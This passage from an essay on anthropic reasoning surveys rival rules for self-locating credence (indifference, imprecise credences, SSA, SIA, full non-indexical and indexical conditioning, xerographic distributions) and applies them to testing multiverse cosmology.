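If a is 80%, this is about 31%. It equals 10% only if a is exactly one half. Once we accept the first two premises, the third is equivalent to the conclusion, so it needs independent support. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that Elga's support for it is circular, because his assertion about the third thought experiment can be justified only by assuming indifference from the start. We can see from the formula how this could happen. If Al learns "someone woke up", he has learned nothing about the coin, as Elga says. But if he learns "I woke up", he needs a prior credence for being each person, and he will end up at 10%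 only if those credences are equal.

Weatherson also rejects the 10%, but doesn't replace it with another number. He compares Al to Jane, whose neighbour Mack always rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane has a credence of 1/6 that the die landed on two. She knows nothing about the horses, and has no precise credence that horse two won. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so her precise credence about the die is tied to her imprecise one about the horse. In the same way, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he had no precise credence about who he was, he may no longer have one about the coin. Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it the same.

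Adlam rejects a different step. She is willing to accept a credence of 10% in the coma case, where the two remaining possibilities belong to different possible worlds and a physical process, the coin toss, decides between them. But she denies that we can carry this number back to the case where both people wake up. If she is right, the conditional probability P(A|B) does not always equal the credence you should have in A after learning B. That is a lot to give up, and one of Elga's cases makes it harder to do so. In that case, both people wake up, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma, depending on the toss. The one who stays awake has then learned exactly the "either-or" information. Weatherson's objection is easier to accept, because he keeps the ordinary rule for learning and only denies that Al has to start with a precise number.

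### Ranges of credence

Weatherson's objection relies on a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player at a fair 37-slot wheel doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot a probability of 1/37. Nobody has a comparable reason for giving a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that being unsure which copy you are is a case of uncertainty, like the nuclear attack. He argues that turning that ignorance into a precise credence and using it to make decisions violates the rule "garbage in, garbage out".

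Weatherson represents uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. For example, Al's credence that he is Al might range from 40% to 60%, and so might his credence that he is the duplicate. Al would then be treating the two possibilities alike without giving either 50%. When there are more than two copies, Weatherson adds the condition that if the set includes one way of distributing credence among them, it must also include every rearrangement of that distribution. The 100 copies could meet this condition and still have a credence in red that ranged from 0 to 100%. If they had a single probability function, the same condition would force them to give each copy 1/100, and so 43% to red.

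Another argument for ranges is that precise equal credences cause problems when there are infinitely many copies. In Weatherson's example, Dr. Evil has made infinitely many immortal duplicates of Morgan and written a serial number on each one's left leg in invisible ink. Every fifty years he wipes their memories and writes the number of wipes so far on their right legs. Every fifty-year stretch of every duplicate's life is indistinguishable from every other, and Morgan wonders how likely it is that her left number is at least as large as her right one. If she learned that the left number was 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers would be small enough, so equal credence would give a probability of zero. If she learned instead that the right number was 68, only 68 left numbers would be too small, so the probability would be one. She therefore knows before looking that reading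 her left leg would make her certain the left number is smaller, while reading her right leg would make her certain it is not.

This violates the plausible rule that if you would have the same credence whichever of several alternatives turned out to be true, you should already have that credence. The violation isn't quite a contradiction, because the rule can fail for infinitely many alternatives if we give up countable additivity, the usual axiom that lets us add the probabilities of an endless list of separate possibilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti was willing to do so, and Weatherson accepts that the case is not conclusive.

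The possibility of infinitely many copies can cause trouble even when its probability is zero. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise, he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates and rolls once for both. He keeps releasing each group and making a new one twice as large until he rolls a six, and if he never does, he tortures everyone. Anyone waiting for a roll seems to have a 1/6 chance of torture. But if there is only one Odysseus, Dr. Evil tortures him, if there are three he tortures two, and if there are seven he tortures four. Whatever the total, he tortures more than half of them, so equal credence seems to give a probability above 1/2. Both cases give reason for caution about Tegmark's argument, which involves infinitely many copies.

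Ranges also create a serious problem, because almost no observation can count against a multiverse theory that gives a range of 0 to 100% to everything at least one copy observes. Narrower ranges would make the theory testable, but we would need a reason for choosing them, and Weatherson's condition about rearrangements doesn't provide one.

### A jar that nobody draws from

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, object to getting a probability from a fraction. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, they argue, that 43% is not yet a probability, because there is no event for it to be the probability of. Once someone mixes the marbles and draws one blindly, the probability of drawing a red one is 43%. If the person favours red marbles, the probability changes but the fraction stays the same. The symmetry that matters is therefore in how the marble is chosen. A dartboard may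 look the same however you rotate it, but this doesn't tell you where a dart will land if the player tends to hit the upper left. With observers, they argue, there is no equivalent of the draw or the throw, since nothing picks out one of the copies and makes it you.

Adlam and Barandes mainly criticize attempts to derive the Born rule in many-worlds quantum mechanics, but they think the same problem affects the cosmological multiverse. They cite the philosopher John Norton's point that no deduction can yield a numerical probability unless its premises already contain some notion of probability. A complete physical description of the 100 observers contains none, so we have to add a rule for turning your ignorance about which observer you are into a numerical credence. Elga does start with a probability, but it is the probability of a coin toss, and he needs his disputed third premise to connect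 it to Al's identity.

Adlam thinks we learned to assign probabilities in cases of "superficially" self-locating uncertainty, and then wrongly carried the habit over to "purely" self-locating cases. Uncertainty is superficially self-locating when it seems to be about your own location but there is also an ordinary fact to find out. If you wake up without a clock and wonder whether it is six or seven, you are also wondering how long a certain person slept, which a biological process determined. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when you already know every fact about the world and only need to know which observer in it is you. Suppose that researchers make two copies of someone, dye the hair of one blue and the other green, and tell both of them which copy is where. Neither knows her own hair colour, and no further fact about the copies would help. But if one dye makes the eyes sting and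 the copies don't know which, the one with sore eyes can ask which colour the researchers used on the person with sore eyes, and that is a factual question.

The objection fails if each copy faces a real chance process. Suppose each of the 100 observers is about to watch a truly random event with a 43% chance of coming out red, and nobody knows any of the results yet. Each should be 43% confident of red whichever copy she is, so it doesn't matter how she divides her credence among the copies. Tegmark can't use this reply, because on his account an observer's location already determines what she will perceive.

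Even if we want to spread our credence equally, we have to decide what to spread it over. A die can land on "one" or "not one", but nobody thinks these deserve 50% each. We give the six faces equal credence because of how people throw dice, and we can check this by throwing one many times. Adlam argues that counting each observer once is also a choice, and that no process exists to justify it. The philosopher Builes, whose defence of indifference she discusses, replies that his principle at least makes clear what to count, namely fully specified locations. Adlam answers that a rule requiring equal credence for the faces of every die would be just as clear, but wrong for weighted dice. Her comparison supports caution about Builes's principle, but we know the dice rule is wrong from the results of throwing weighted dice. She doesn't have a corresponding case in which equal credence among copies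 has failed.

### Whose winnings count

Garriga and Vilenkin defend their assumption of typicality by considering bets. They say some observers who follow it will guess wrong, but "there will be more winners than losers". They make this argument for classes of observers who may differ in ways they haven't discovered. For exact copies, they only point out that nothing distinguishes the copies. But the betting argument applies to exact copies too. If all 100 copies have to guess a colour at even odds, they should guess blue, and 57 of them will win.

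This doesn't yet support a credence of 43%, since anyone whose credence in red was below 50% would make the same guess. To single out 43%, suppose each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if she sees red. The copies all think alike, so either all of them buy or none do. If they buy at 43 cents each, the group pays $43 and collects $43. It would profit at any lower price and lose money at any higher one, so in this sense 43% is the right number for the group.

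But it isn't clear why you should care about the group's total. Suppose you think that a dollar won or lost by someone who sees red matters twice as much as a dollar won or lost by someone who sees blue. The break-even price is then about 60 cents, because 43 × 2 × 40 cents is roughly equal to 57 × 60 cents. You would bet as if your credence in red were 60%. Adlam argues that once you have decided how much each copy's winnings matter, the best betting credences are always those weights, scaled to add up to 1. Negative weights would lead the copies to accept bets on which all of them lost, but any other weights are allowed. On this view, the credences only record how much you care about each copy, and rationality doesn't require you to care about any particular copies.

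She adapts a bizarre example from the philosopher David Albert, in which researchers make five copies of a person, keep them in comas for a year, and give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They feed each copy in proportion to her number. When the copies wake, each has to bet on her number before she can tell how heavy she is. If all winnings count equally, they should bet on 1, because two of them have it. If winnings count in proportion to body mass, they may do better to bet on 10. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* gives a less odd example, in which seven duplicates have hair in the colours of the rainbow and the red-haired one will die shortly afterwards. The copies could reasonably decide to ignore her winnings, since she won't live to spend them.

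This won't satisfy a selfish bettor. She wants her own winnings, not a weighted total of everyone's, and caring more about a copy doesn't make her more likely to be that copy. Adlam replies that nothing could show which credences would serve her purpose best. The bettor sees one colour, and the ideal credence in it would have been 100%. She can't repeat the experiment to find a frequency, because if we could follow one copy from round to round, we could identify her by her earlier results, and the uncertainty would no longer be purely self-locating. This seems right, but it shows only that betting can't establish the selfish bettor's credence, not that her credence is really a measure of caring.

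Garriga and Vilenkin give an example where the right bet depends on who is making it. Suppose there are equal numbers of large civilizations, each with 900 citizens, and small ones, each with 100. Nobody knows which kind they live in. Each civilization also has one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal its size. Half the astronomers live in large civilizations, so an astronomer should assign a 50% probability to finding that her civilization is large. But nine out of ten ordinary citizens live in large civilizations, so a citizen should assign 90%, and the astronomer should advise citizens to do so. Garriga and Vilenkin explain the difference by the fact that the astronomer knows she is an astronomer. They also allow that the same person may want to bet differently for herself than for her whole civilization, which is very close to Adlam's point about choosing whose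 winnings count.

The betting argument therefore depends on counting every copy's winnings equally. Someone choosing a policy for all her copies might well accept this. Adlam says that conclusions reached this way should state the condition openly: if you care equally about all of your copies, you should act as though each is equally likely to be you.

### Symmetry without a draw

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think we don't need to suppose that observers are actually drawn at random. When they describe an observer as randomly selected, they only mean that we should use equal probabilities, which they justify by the symmetry of what we know. They mention the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show prize is behind one of three doors. You can give each door a probability of 1/3 at the start without believing that anyone placed the prize at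 random. They also imagine a professor writing a program that will analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be the user.

But someone did put the prize behind a door. Adlam and Barandes would say that our credences reflect what we know or assume about how people place prizes, just as with the darts. The professor's program has a different problem. If only one observer uses it, we again need a selection process to determine which one. If all N observers use it, there is no single user to predict.

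A better example for Brewer and colleagues might be a digit of pi that you have never looked up. No process selected it, and it couldn't have been different, but it still seems sensible to be 10% confident that it is a 7. So the lack of a random draw can't by itself rule out a probability. Adlam could reply that you can test this credence on the digits you do look up, about a tenth of which are 7s, and that there is no such test for copies. You could go through many duplications and remember a long list of colours, and most of the people at the end would remember roughly the expected fractions. But "most" here counts each person equally, and whether to do that is the point in dispute.

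Builes has another argument from symmetry. If you were more confident of being one particular copy than any other, all your copies would also be more confident of being that copy, because they have the same evidence. They would then disagree about which of them was that copy. Adlam replies that this is strange only if there is a single rational way to assign credences, which she denies.

Adlam credits Kelvin McQueen with an objection that is harder for her to answer. If you should be certain of seeing red when all 100 copies will see it, it seems you should be nearly certain when 99 will. Adlam replies that the first case is special because you know something about everyone who has your experiences, and a single exception would make it false, however many copies there are. Her position is consistent, but it allows you to be 99% confident that you are the only one of a million copies who will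 see blue. Pointing out that almost everyone who reasoned this way would be wrong doesn't refute her, because that again counts the copies equally, but it is hard to imagine anyone sincerely being that confident.

If you must have a single precise credence for each copy and must not favour any copy without a reason, symmetry gives 43%. Weatherson rejects the first condition and Adlam rejects the second, and the defences refute neither. The marble jar shows that a fraction doesn't give a probability without a rule like indifference, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Without such a rule, a physicist who observed something that only one copy in a million observes could say she was that copy and keep her theory. Anyone who wants to test multiverse theories therefore has a practical reason to adopt the indifference principle, though this is not evidence that it is true.

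## Which observers must be counted

To predict what you will see next, you should count the observers who have exactly your memories and perceptions. Any wider class includes people you know you are not, and you would need information you don't have to pick out a narrower one. The example of the astronomer and the citizens shows how much a single piece of information can matter.

When one civilization has 900 citizens and another has 100, a citizen should assign probability 9/10 to living in the large one, while an astronomer who takes her job into account should assign 1/2. Garriga and Vilenkin add that she can pass her information on. Suppose she picks one citizen at random and befriends him. His chance of being picked was 1/900 in the large civilization and 1/100 in the small one. Since 9/10 × 1/900 and 1/10 × 1/100 are both 1/1,000, he should now assign 1/2 as well.

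Nobody can calculate with a complete list of someone's memories, so physicists count a wider class of observers, leaving out details they think make no difference. To predict the combined mass of the three kinds of neutrino, Garriga and Vilenkin would count all human-like observers who have measured the same values as we have for the other constants of nature. This class ignores irrelevant memories, such as a pet's name, but it also ignores the number of galaxy clusters observed, which does bear on neutrino masses. Leaving that number out makes the prediction less accurate, but they would still use the wider class until someone can do the calculation for the narrower one.

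The class of observers who share all your perceptions is much less useful for judging a theory by data you already have. Everyone in the class has seen those data, so the data have probability 1 within it on any theory that allows at least one such observer. For a new measurement, you can avoid this problem by using the class you belonged to just before you looked, whose members went on to get different results. If a theory implies that only one in a thousand of them got your result, that result counts against the theory. But all your earlier data went into defining this class, so those data can't count against a theory in which hardly anyone ever sees a sky like ours.

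### Someone makes every observation

If the world is large enough, we can't compare theories simply by asking how probable each makes our data, as Bostrom (2002) explains in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*. Black holes emit radiation at random, and there is a minute probability that one will emit any given object, including a human brain that seems to remember reading "2.7 kelvin" off an instrument. With infinitely many black holes, this is certain to happen somewhere. Ordinary error can also produce misleading observations. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that even a careful scientific observation has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The observable universe quite likely has more than a billion inhabited planets, so somebody has probably made a careful observation that was badly misleading.

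Now compare two theories of a very large world. According to T₁, the temperature of the microwave background is about 2.7 kelvin, which is what we measure, and according to T₂ it is 3.1. Let E be the statement that someone observes 2.7. By Bayes' theorem,

P(T₁|E) = P(E|T₁) × P(T₁) / P(E)

Since E is practically certain under both theories, P(E|T₁) and P(E) are both about 1, and the credence in T₁ doesn't change. The same goes for T₂ and for any other result. Astronomers could use their telescopes to learn that the world is very large, but they could learn nothing more from them after that.

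Restricting the evidence to truthful observations doesn't help much. Random fluctuations can also produce a small patch of space that really is at 2.7 kelvin, with a working instrument and someone to read it. Bostrom allows that fluctuations might not produce anything as large as a supercluster of galaxies, but then the restriction would help only with observations of very large things.

His solution is to use a stronger statement of the evidence, that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin. A theory can make it certain that somebody observes this without making it likely that we do. To calculate how likely we are to observe it, he proposes the self-sampling assumption (SSA), that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. If nine observers in ten measure 2.7 kelvin under T₁, and one in a billion does under T₂, your measurement favours T₁ by 900 million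 to one.

Bostrom illustrates SSA with a coin toss that decides the beards of three people in separate rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You are one of the three, and you see in a mirror that your beard is black. Under SSA, this has probability 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If you had learned only that someone has a black beard, your credence would have stayed at 1/2, since someone has one whichever way the coin lands. SSA is a rule for forming credences, much like the rule that you should be 30% confident of an event if you know its physical chance is 30%. Bostrom doesn't think that anything physically assigned you to a body.

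### A class of one's own choosing

SSA requires a reference class. Bostrom uses all observers who will ever exist in his paper and postpones the question of how to choose the class. The choice matters a great deal because it determines C, the number of observers in the class according to a given theory. Let D be the number of those observers who have your data. Neal writes that if two theories start with equal credence, SSA makes each theory's new credence proportional to D/C.

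For example, suppose theory A implies 1,000 observers, 10 of whom have your data, and theory B implies 100 observers, five of whom do. If the class is everyone, your data have a probability of 1% on A and 5% on B, so B ends up with 5/6 of the credence if the two theories started equal. If the class is only those who share your data, the probability is 1 on both theories and your credences don't change. Intermediate classes give other probabilities.

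The best-known consequence of SSA is the Doomsday Argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human being. If there will be 200 billion humans in total, the probability that a random human has your place in the order of births is one in 200 billion. If there will be 200 trillion, it is a thousand times smaller. According to the argument, you should therefore shift your credence towards early extinction by a factor of a thousand. Neal finds this absurd, mainly because the size of the shift depends on whom you include. Bostrom has compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, on which people may reasonably differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, but choosing a reference class is at most an ethical judgement, so it shouldn't affect what we believe about dangers such as asteroids. This seems a fair objection to using SSA on its own.

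### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the dependence on the class. Under this rule, you treat your own existence as evidence that there are many observers, so each theory's prior goes up in proportion to C. Combining this with SSA gives C × D/C = D, and C cancels. The only thing that matters is how many observers have your data, provided that the class includes all of them:

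| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| All observers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Observers with your data | 10 | 5 |
| Credence under SSA, counting all observers | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Credence under SSA, counting only those with your data | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credence under SSA and SIA together | 2/3 | 1/3 |

SIA also cancels the Doomsday Argument, because a larger total population makes your birth rank less likely but makes your existence more likely by the same factor. SIA gives the answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Tegmark's uniform prior over locations has the same effect as SIA if only one structure exists.

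The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher. Neal gives a version in which two cosmological theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one implies about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the more populous theory is a trillion times more likely. Physicists then run an experiment that favours the other theory by a million to one, but the philosopher still prefers the populous theory by a million to one. Almost no experiment could change his mind, because the chance that someone botched or faked it will nearly always be greater than one in a trillion.

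Neal thinks the philosopher may be right if the theories agree about the size of the universe and disagree only about how densely life fills it. He uses a real theory, proposed by the astrophysicist Marochnik, that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains a tenth of the stars, and the rival theory is that such planets form throughout the galaxy. If the two theories start out equally probable, SIA makes the zone theory ten times less probable than its rival, because the zone theory implies a tenth as many observers. We then discover that the Sun is in the zone. This is certain under the zone theory but has a probability of 1/10 under its rival, so the theories become equally probable again. Without SIA, the discovery makes the zone theory ten times as probable as its rival.

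To decide which is right, he imagines that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live inside every star, and that we talk to the ones in the Sun. If they count only beings like themselves, they have no reason to adjust their probabilities at the start. They first learn that their star has an inhabited planet, which is ten times less likely on the zone theory. They then learn that their star is in the zone, which is ten times more likely on that theory, so the two facts together favor neither theory. Similarly, someone who finds a certain fish in an acidic lake learns nothing about whether it also lives in other lakes.

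We would then have exactly the same astronomical data as the star-beings, but without SIA we would favour the zone theory by ten to one and they wouldn't. We could restore agreement by putting both kinds of being in one reference class, but then our opinion about planets would depend on how many creatures live inside stars. If star-beings are rare compared with people on planets, everyone would favour the zone theory by ten to one. If they are much more common, everyone would consider the two theories about equally likely. With SIA, the theories are equally likely in every version.

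This is a strong argument for SIA when theories differ only in the density of life. But Neal thinks we can draw no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe. Rival theories of the multiverse often differ in size, and SIA would favour an infinite universe infinitely over any finite one, even before any astronomical observations.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal prefers to avoid both assumptions. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), your evidence is that someone exists with all your memories, even minor ones such as the name of your kindergarten teacher. The rule is "non-indexical" because it leaves out the fact that this someone is you.

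He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you take your evidence to be only that some subject got this sequence, your credence that there are 20 subjects becomes 6.9%, and your credence that there is only one becomes 0.93%. That can't be right, because your particular sequence should be irrelevant. But you also know that a subject with your age, your hair colour, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding got this sequence. The probability that any one subject fits all this is tiny, so the probability that at least one of n subjects does is almost exactly n times as large. Your credence that there are n subjects then becomes n/210, which is 9.5% for 20 subjects and 0.48% for one. You would get the same answer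 by reasoning that you were more likely to be recruited for a larger experiment.

The general formula, for N observers who each have a probability ε of having your memories, is

P(someone has your memories) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε when Nε is small

As long as Nε is small, FNC gives the same results as SSA combined with SIA, without needing a reference class. It also explains why we can trust the 2.7 kelvin reading. Many observers may have made mistaken measurements, but hardly any of them also have the rest of your memories.

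The approximation fails once copies become likely. Suppose that ε is one in a million. With 1,000 observers, the probability that someone has your memories is about 0.1%, and with 100 it is about 0.01%, so FNC favours the larger population by ten to one. With 100 million observers the probability is practically 1, and with 10 million it is already 99.995%, so FNC no longer favours either population, although one is still ten times the size of the other. Measurements are affected in the same way. In an infinite space, someone has all your memories, including the memory of reading 2.7 kelvin, even if the true temperature is 3.1. Both theories therefore assign probability 1 to someone having your memories, and the reading can't distinguish between them, which is Bostrom's problem again.

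Neal is aware of this and limits his argument to universes too small to contain copies, though they can still be very large. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stores a single bit, there are about 10^(3 × 10^10) possible sets of memories. He estimates that even with an inhabited planet around every star, the observable universe would contain at most about 10^42 observers over its whole history. He warns that taking the existence of copies seriously might force us to change much else, since it is hard to see why anyone should strive for a good outcome here if every outcome happens somewhere. Setting copies aside may be reasonable for most problems, but Tegmark's argument starts from their existence, so FNC can't help us test the theories that argument applies to.

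### Alice from Wales

Brewer and colleagues keep Neal's idea of using all your memories and add a sampling step. They call their rule full indexical conditioning (FIC), a name that Neal had mentioned in passing. If a reasoner called Alice wants to test a theory, she asks how probable it makes two things together, that someone with her exact memories exists and that this person is the one selected from all observers:

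P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

The first factor is FNC and the second is a form of SSA.

In their main example, Alice was born in Wales and has spent her life in a prison cell. She has read about Wales and the USA but has no idea how many people live in either. Each Welsh person has a tiny probability ε of matching Alice in every detail, so the probability that she exists is ε times the population of Wales. Multiplying this by the probability of selecting her, which is 1 divided by the combined population of the two countries, gives ε times the Welsh share of that population. If Alice began by thinking every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, her credence that Wales is the larger country was 1/2. Her new credence in each share is proportional to that share, so her credence that Wales is larger rises to 3/4. Wales is in fact much smaller,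 and someone born in Monaco would reach the same conclusion about Monaco. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method will mislead people who happen to get unusual data.

They also argue that the choice of reference class causes no problems. Suppose we select Alice from the United Kingdom and North America instead. The formula now contains the Welsh share of this larger population, which is the British share of the larger population multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. Alice has learned something about each of these fractions, and her conclusions about them are consistent. The class only has to be large enough for the question. If it contains only Alice, the sampling factor disappears and FIC becomes FNC.

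The sampling factor makes a large difference to how common we should think life is. Suppose Alice starts with equal credence in every power of ten, down to some very small number, for the probability that life arises on a suitable planet. Under FNC, her existence alone makes her 99.9% confident that the probability is above one in a thousand, which is the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning again. Under FIC, a theory with M observers multiplies the probability that Alice exists by M and divides the probability that she is selected by M, so M cancels. She learns only that the universe probably had a reasonable chance of producing at least one observer.

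FIC still works if observers have copies, although the examples Brewer and colleagues give assume that a second Alice is very unlikely. If there are many Alices, the first factor is about 1, and the second becomes the fraction of all observers who are Alices. This fraction can differ between theories, so the data can still favour one of them. In a very large world, then, FIC amounts to SSA with a wide reference class. It also supports a mild form of the Doomsday Argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept. They think the larger class changes only which total population the argument is about.

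### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject the idea that we should reason as random members of any such class. They imagine two theories of how life develops. In one, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us, and in the other, Jupiter is empty. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) explains that if we treat ourselves as typical observers in the Solar System, the fact that we are human is evidence that Jupiter is empty. Suppose the first theory implies 99 Jovians for every human. We would then have a 1% chance of being human if that theory is true, and would be certain to be human if Jupiter is empty. Starting from equal credences, we should be more than 99% confident, without having looked at Jupiter, that there are no Jovians.

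FIC gives the same result, because the question is about Jovians and so the class has to include them. According to Hartle and Srednicki, the mistake, which they call the "selection fallacy", is the factor H/(H + J), where H and J are the numbers of humans and Jovians. This factor would be correct if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the Solar System and it had turned out to be human. But nobody did this. Some beings on Earth noticed that they existed, called themselves humans and counted themselves, and nothing on Jupiter affected the count. A theory should be judged by how probable it makes the known number of humans, summed over every possible number of Jovians. Hartle and Srednicki add that they are both human, and that nobody would square the factor for that reason. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a defender of SSA can treat one author as a random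 draw and then expect the co-author to come from the same planet.

They don't object to someone preferring theories in which we are typical, as long as that person admits that the preference is part of their priors. But such preferences have a poor record. In 1698, Christiaan Huygens assumed that Earth is a typical planet and concluded that the other planets also have inhabitants and a clear liquid that serves them as water.

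Hartle and Srednicki also say that no observational data support the claim that we are typical of any class of observers. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) answers that anyone can collect such data in a few minutes by listing facts about themselves and comparing each with the world's population. This is good evidence that most people are fairly typical humans, but not about how humans compare with Jovians, and the paper relies on a thought experiment to extend the conclusion to other worlds.

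Unlike Hartle and Srednicki, Garriga and Vilenkin argue that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence against it. They say experimenters already do this when they report a result with an error bar, since they treat their data as a typical draw from a bell curve. They avoid the absurd conclusion about Jupiter by adopting SIA, at least for the sake of argument. Someone who knows only that he is an intelligent being in the Solar System should then multiply the odds that Jupiter is inhabited by 100, because there would be 100 times as many such beings if it were. When he learns that he is on Earth, he should divide the odds by 100, because the probability of finding himself there is 1/100 if Jupiter is inhabited and 1 if it isn't. This returns the odds to their original value.

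This works, but SIA also leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Both theories about Jupiter imply the same number of humans, so D is the same and only C changes, whereas the philosopher's theories differ in how many observers are in our situation. Someone who adopts SIA to avoid concluding anything about Jovians must therefore accept that our existence favours theories with more people like us.

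### What it costs to ignore the others

If Hartle and Srednicki are right that other observers are irrelevant, very large theories become nearly impossible to tell apart. Their own model makes this clear. A universe goes through N cycles, each of which is either red or blue, and in each cycle there is a probability p that an observer exists to see the colour. We see red. They take our data to be that at least one red cycle contains an observer. If R cycles are red, the likelihood is

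1 − (1 − p)^R

Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and p is 10%. If all of them are red, the probability that at least one observer sees red is practically 1. If only 100 are red, it is 99.997%. Seeing red is therefore almost no evidence for either theory, although nine in ten observers would see blue if the second theory were true. If p is one in a million, so that we are probably the only observers, the probabilities are close to 0.1% and 0.01%, and seeing red favours the all-red theory by ten to one. The same observation is weaker evidence just because the universe has more observers. Hartle and Srednicki accept this consequence.

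In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) imagines one region where an observer sees data D₁ and 999 regions where observers see D₂. Each data set is certain to exist, so the probabilities that they exist add up to 2. Page thinks this shows that these are the wrong probabilities for testing a theory, because one observer can't see both data sets at once. He proposes a normalization principle, under which the probabilities that a theory gives to all possible observations must add up to 1. If the regions count equally, D₁ gets 0.001 and D₂ gets 0.999.

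Without this principle, he argues, the best theory would be that everything possible exists, because that theory is very simple and makes every observation certain. He calls it "a cheat, like putting the theory on steroids" to replace the probability of observing data with the probability that the data exist somewhere. He agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that nobody selected us at random but thinks we may calculate as if somebody had. He compares this to many-worlds quantum mechanics, where every branch is real but physicists still calculate as if a measurement picked one.

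Page argues that a theory on which we are unusual starts at a disadvantage but can still be more probable than its rivals if it is simple enough. A theory on which nothing exists except your own data would make those data certain, but it would be complex because it would have to list them all. Page suggests that people reject solipsism for a similar reason, since a world with other people in it is a simpler hypothesis even though it makes your own experiences less likely.

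Page's argument shows that we need probabilities that add up to 1, but it doesn't determine what they are. We could satisfy the principle by giving D₁ and D₂ a probability of 1/2 each. Weighting the regions equally is, as he says, "quite reasonable", but it is a further assumption.

### Testing the assumption along with the theory

Two years after presenting the Jovian example, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) proposed a way to handle such assumptions in *Science in a Very Large Universe*. They distinguish third-person probabilities, which are about what the universe contains, from first-person probabilities, which are about what we will observe. Hartle and Hertog (2015), in *The Observer Strikes Back*, note that what is most likely to occur is not always what we are most likely to see. A physical theory T supplies only third-person probabilities. To get first-person probabilities, we have to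 add the probability that we are each of the observers we might be. Srednicki and Hartle call this list of probabilities a xerographic distribution, written ξ. They call the pair (T, ξ) a framework, and they argue that observations only ever test the whole framework.

SSA with different reference classes then becomes a set of different choices of ξ. In the red and blue model, if ξ is spread evenly over the observers who see red, the likelihood is the same as before, 1 − (1 − p)^R, and the data can't separate the theories. If ξ is spread evenly over all observers, the likelihood is

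(R/N) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The bracketed term is the same for both theories, so the all-red theory is favored by a factor of N/R however many cycles there are. In our example, that factor is ten.

We can also hold the theory fixed and compare choices of ξ. The distribution over observers who see red always does at least as well as any other, but Srednicki and Hartle call this trivial because that distribution assumes the data it is supposed to explain. They put more weight on whether a framework makes definite predictions that later prove true. Suppose that laboratories all over a very large universe measure the same constant, and a few get badly wrong values by chance. If we assume that our laboratory is typical, we predict that the next measurement will agree with the average so far. If it does, that supports both the value and the assumption. Srednicki and Hartle also allow us to assume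 that we are atypical if we couldn't otherwise make predictions, for instance in a universe where most observers with our data are chance fluctuations.

Stating the typicality assumption explicitly is an improvement, but the freedom to choose ξ can protect a false theory from contrary data. Someone who believed that the microwave background is at 3.1 kelvin could add a ξ that placed us in one of the rare patches where instruments read 2.7 kelvin. If the patch were large and lasting enough, the theory and ξ together would keep predicting our results correctly. We would have to reject the combination for its low prior, because it gives us a special place only to save the theory. Srednicki and Hartle want every typicality assumption to have a prior below 1, but they give no general rule for setting these priors.

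Azhar (2018), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, used their method to test how well the assumption of typicality performs, which for him means that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who share our data. He proved that, for a fixed theory, no other distribution he considered gives our data a higher likelihood. But another distribution can give a higher likelihood when it is combined with a different theory. In a universe of three cycles, typicality combined with a theory on which one cycle is red gives a likelihood of p for seeing red. If the theory instead says that the first two cycles are red and the third is blue, and we assume that we are equally likely to be any observer in the first two, the likelihood is p(2 − p). This is higher than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. For p = 1/2, it is 3/4.

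In another of Azhar's comparisons, which framework has the higher likelihood depends on p. If two of the three cycles are red and we could be any observer in any cycle, the likelihood is (2/3)p(p² − 3p + 3). This is higher than p when p is below about 0.63 and lower when p is above that. Azhar concludes that we should find the framework with the highest overall probability and infer from it how typical we are, rather than insist on typicality in advance.

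His examples show that typicality doesn't guarantee the best score. But in both of them the competing theory also has more red cycles, which is an advantage for anyone who has just seen red. His version of typicality does so well for a fixed theory because everyone in its reference class has already seen red, and for the same reason that class can't be used to test a theory.

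## How to weigh observers when there are infinitely many

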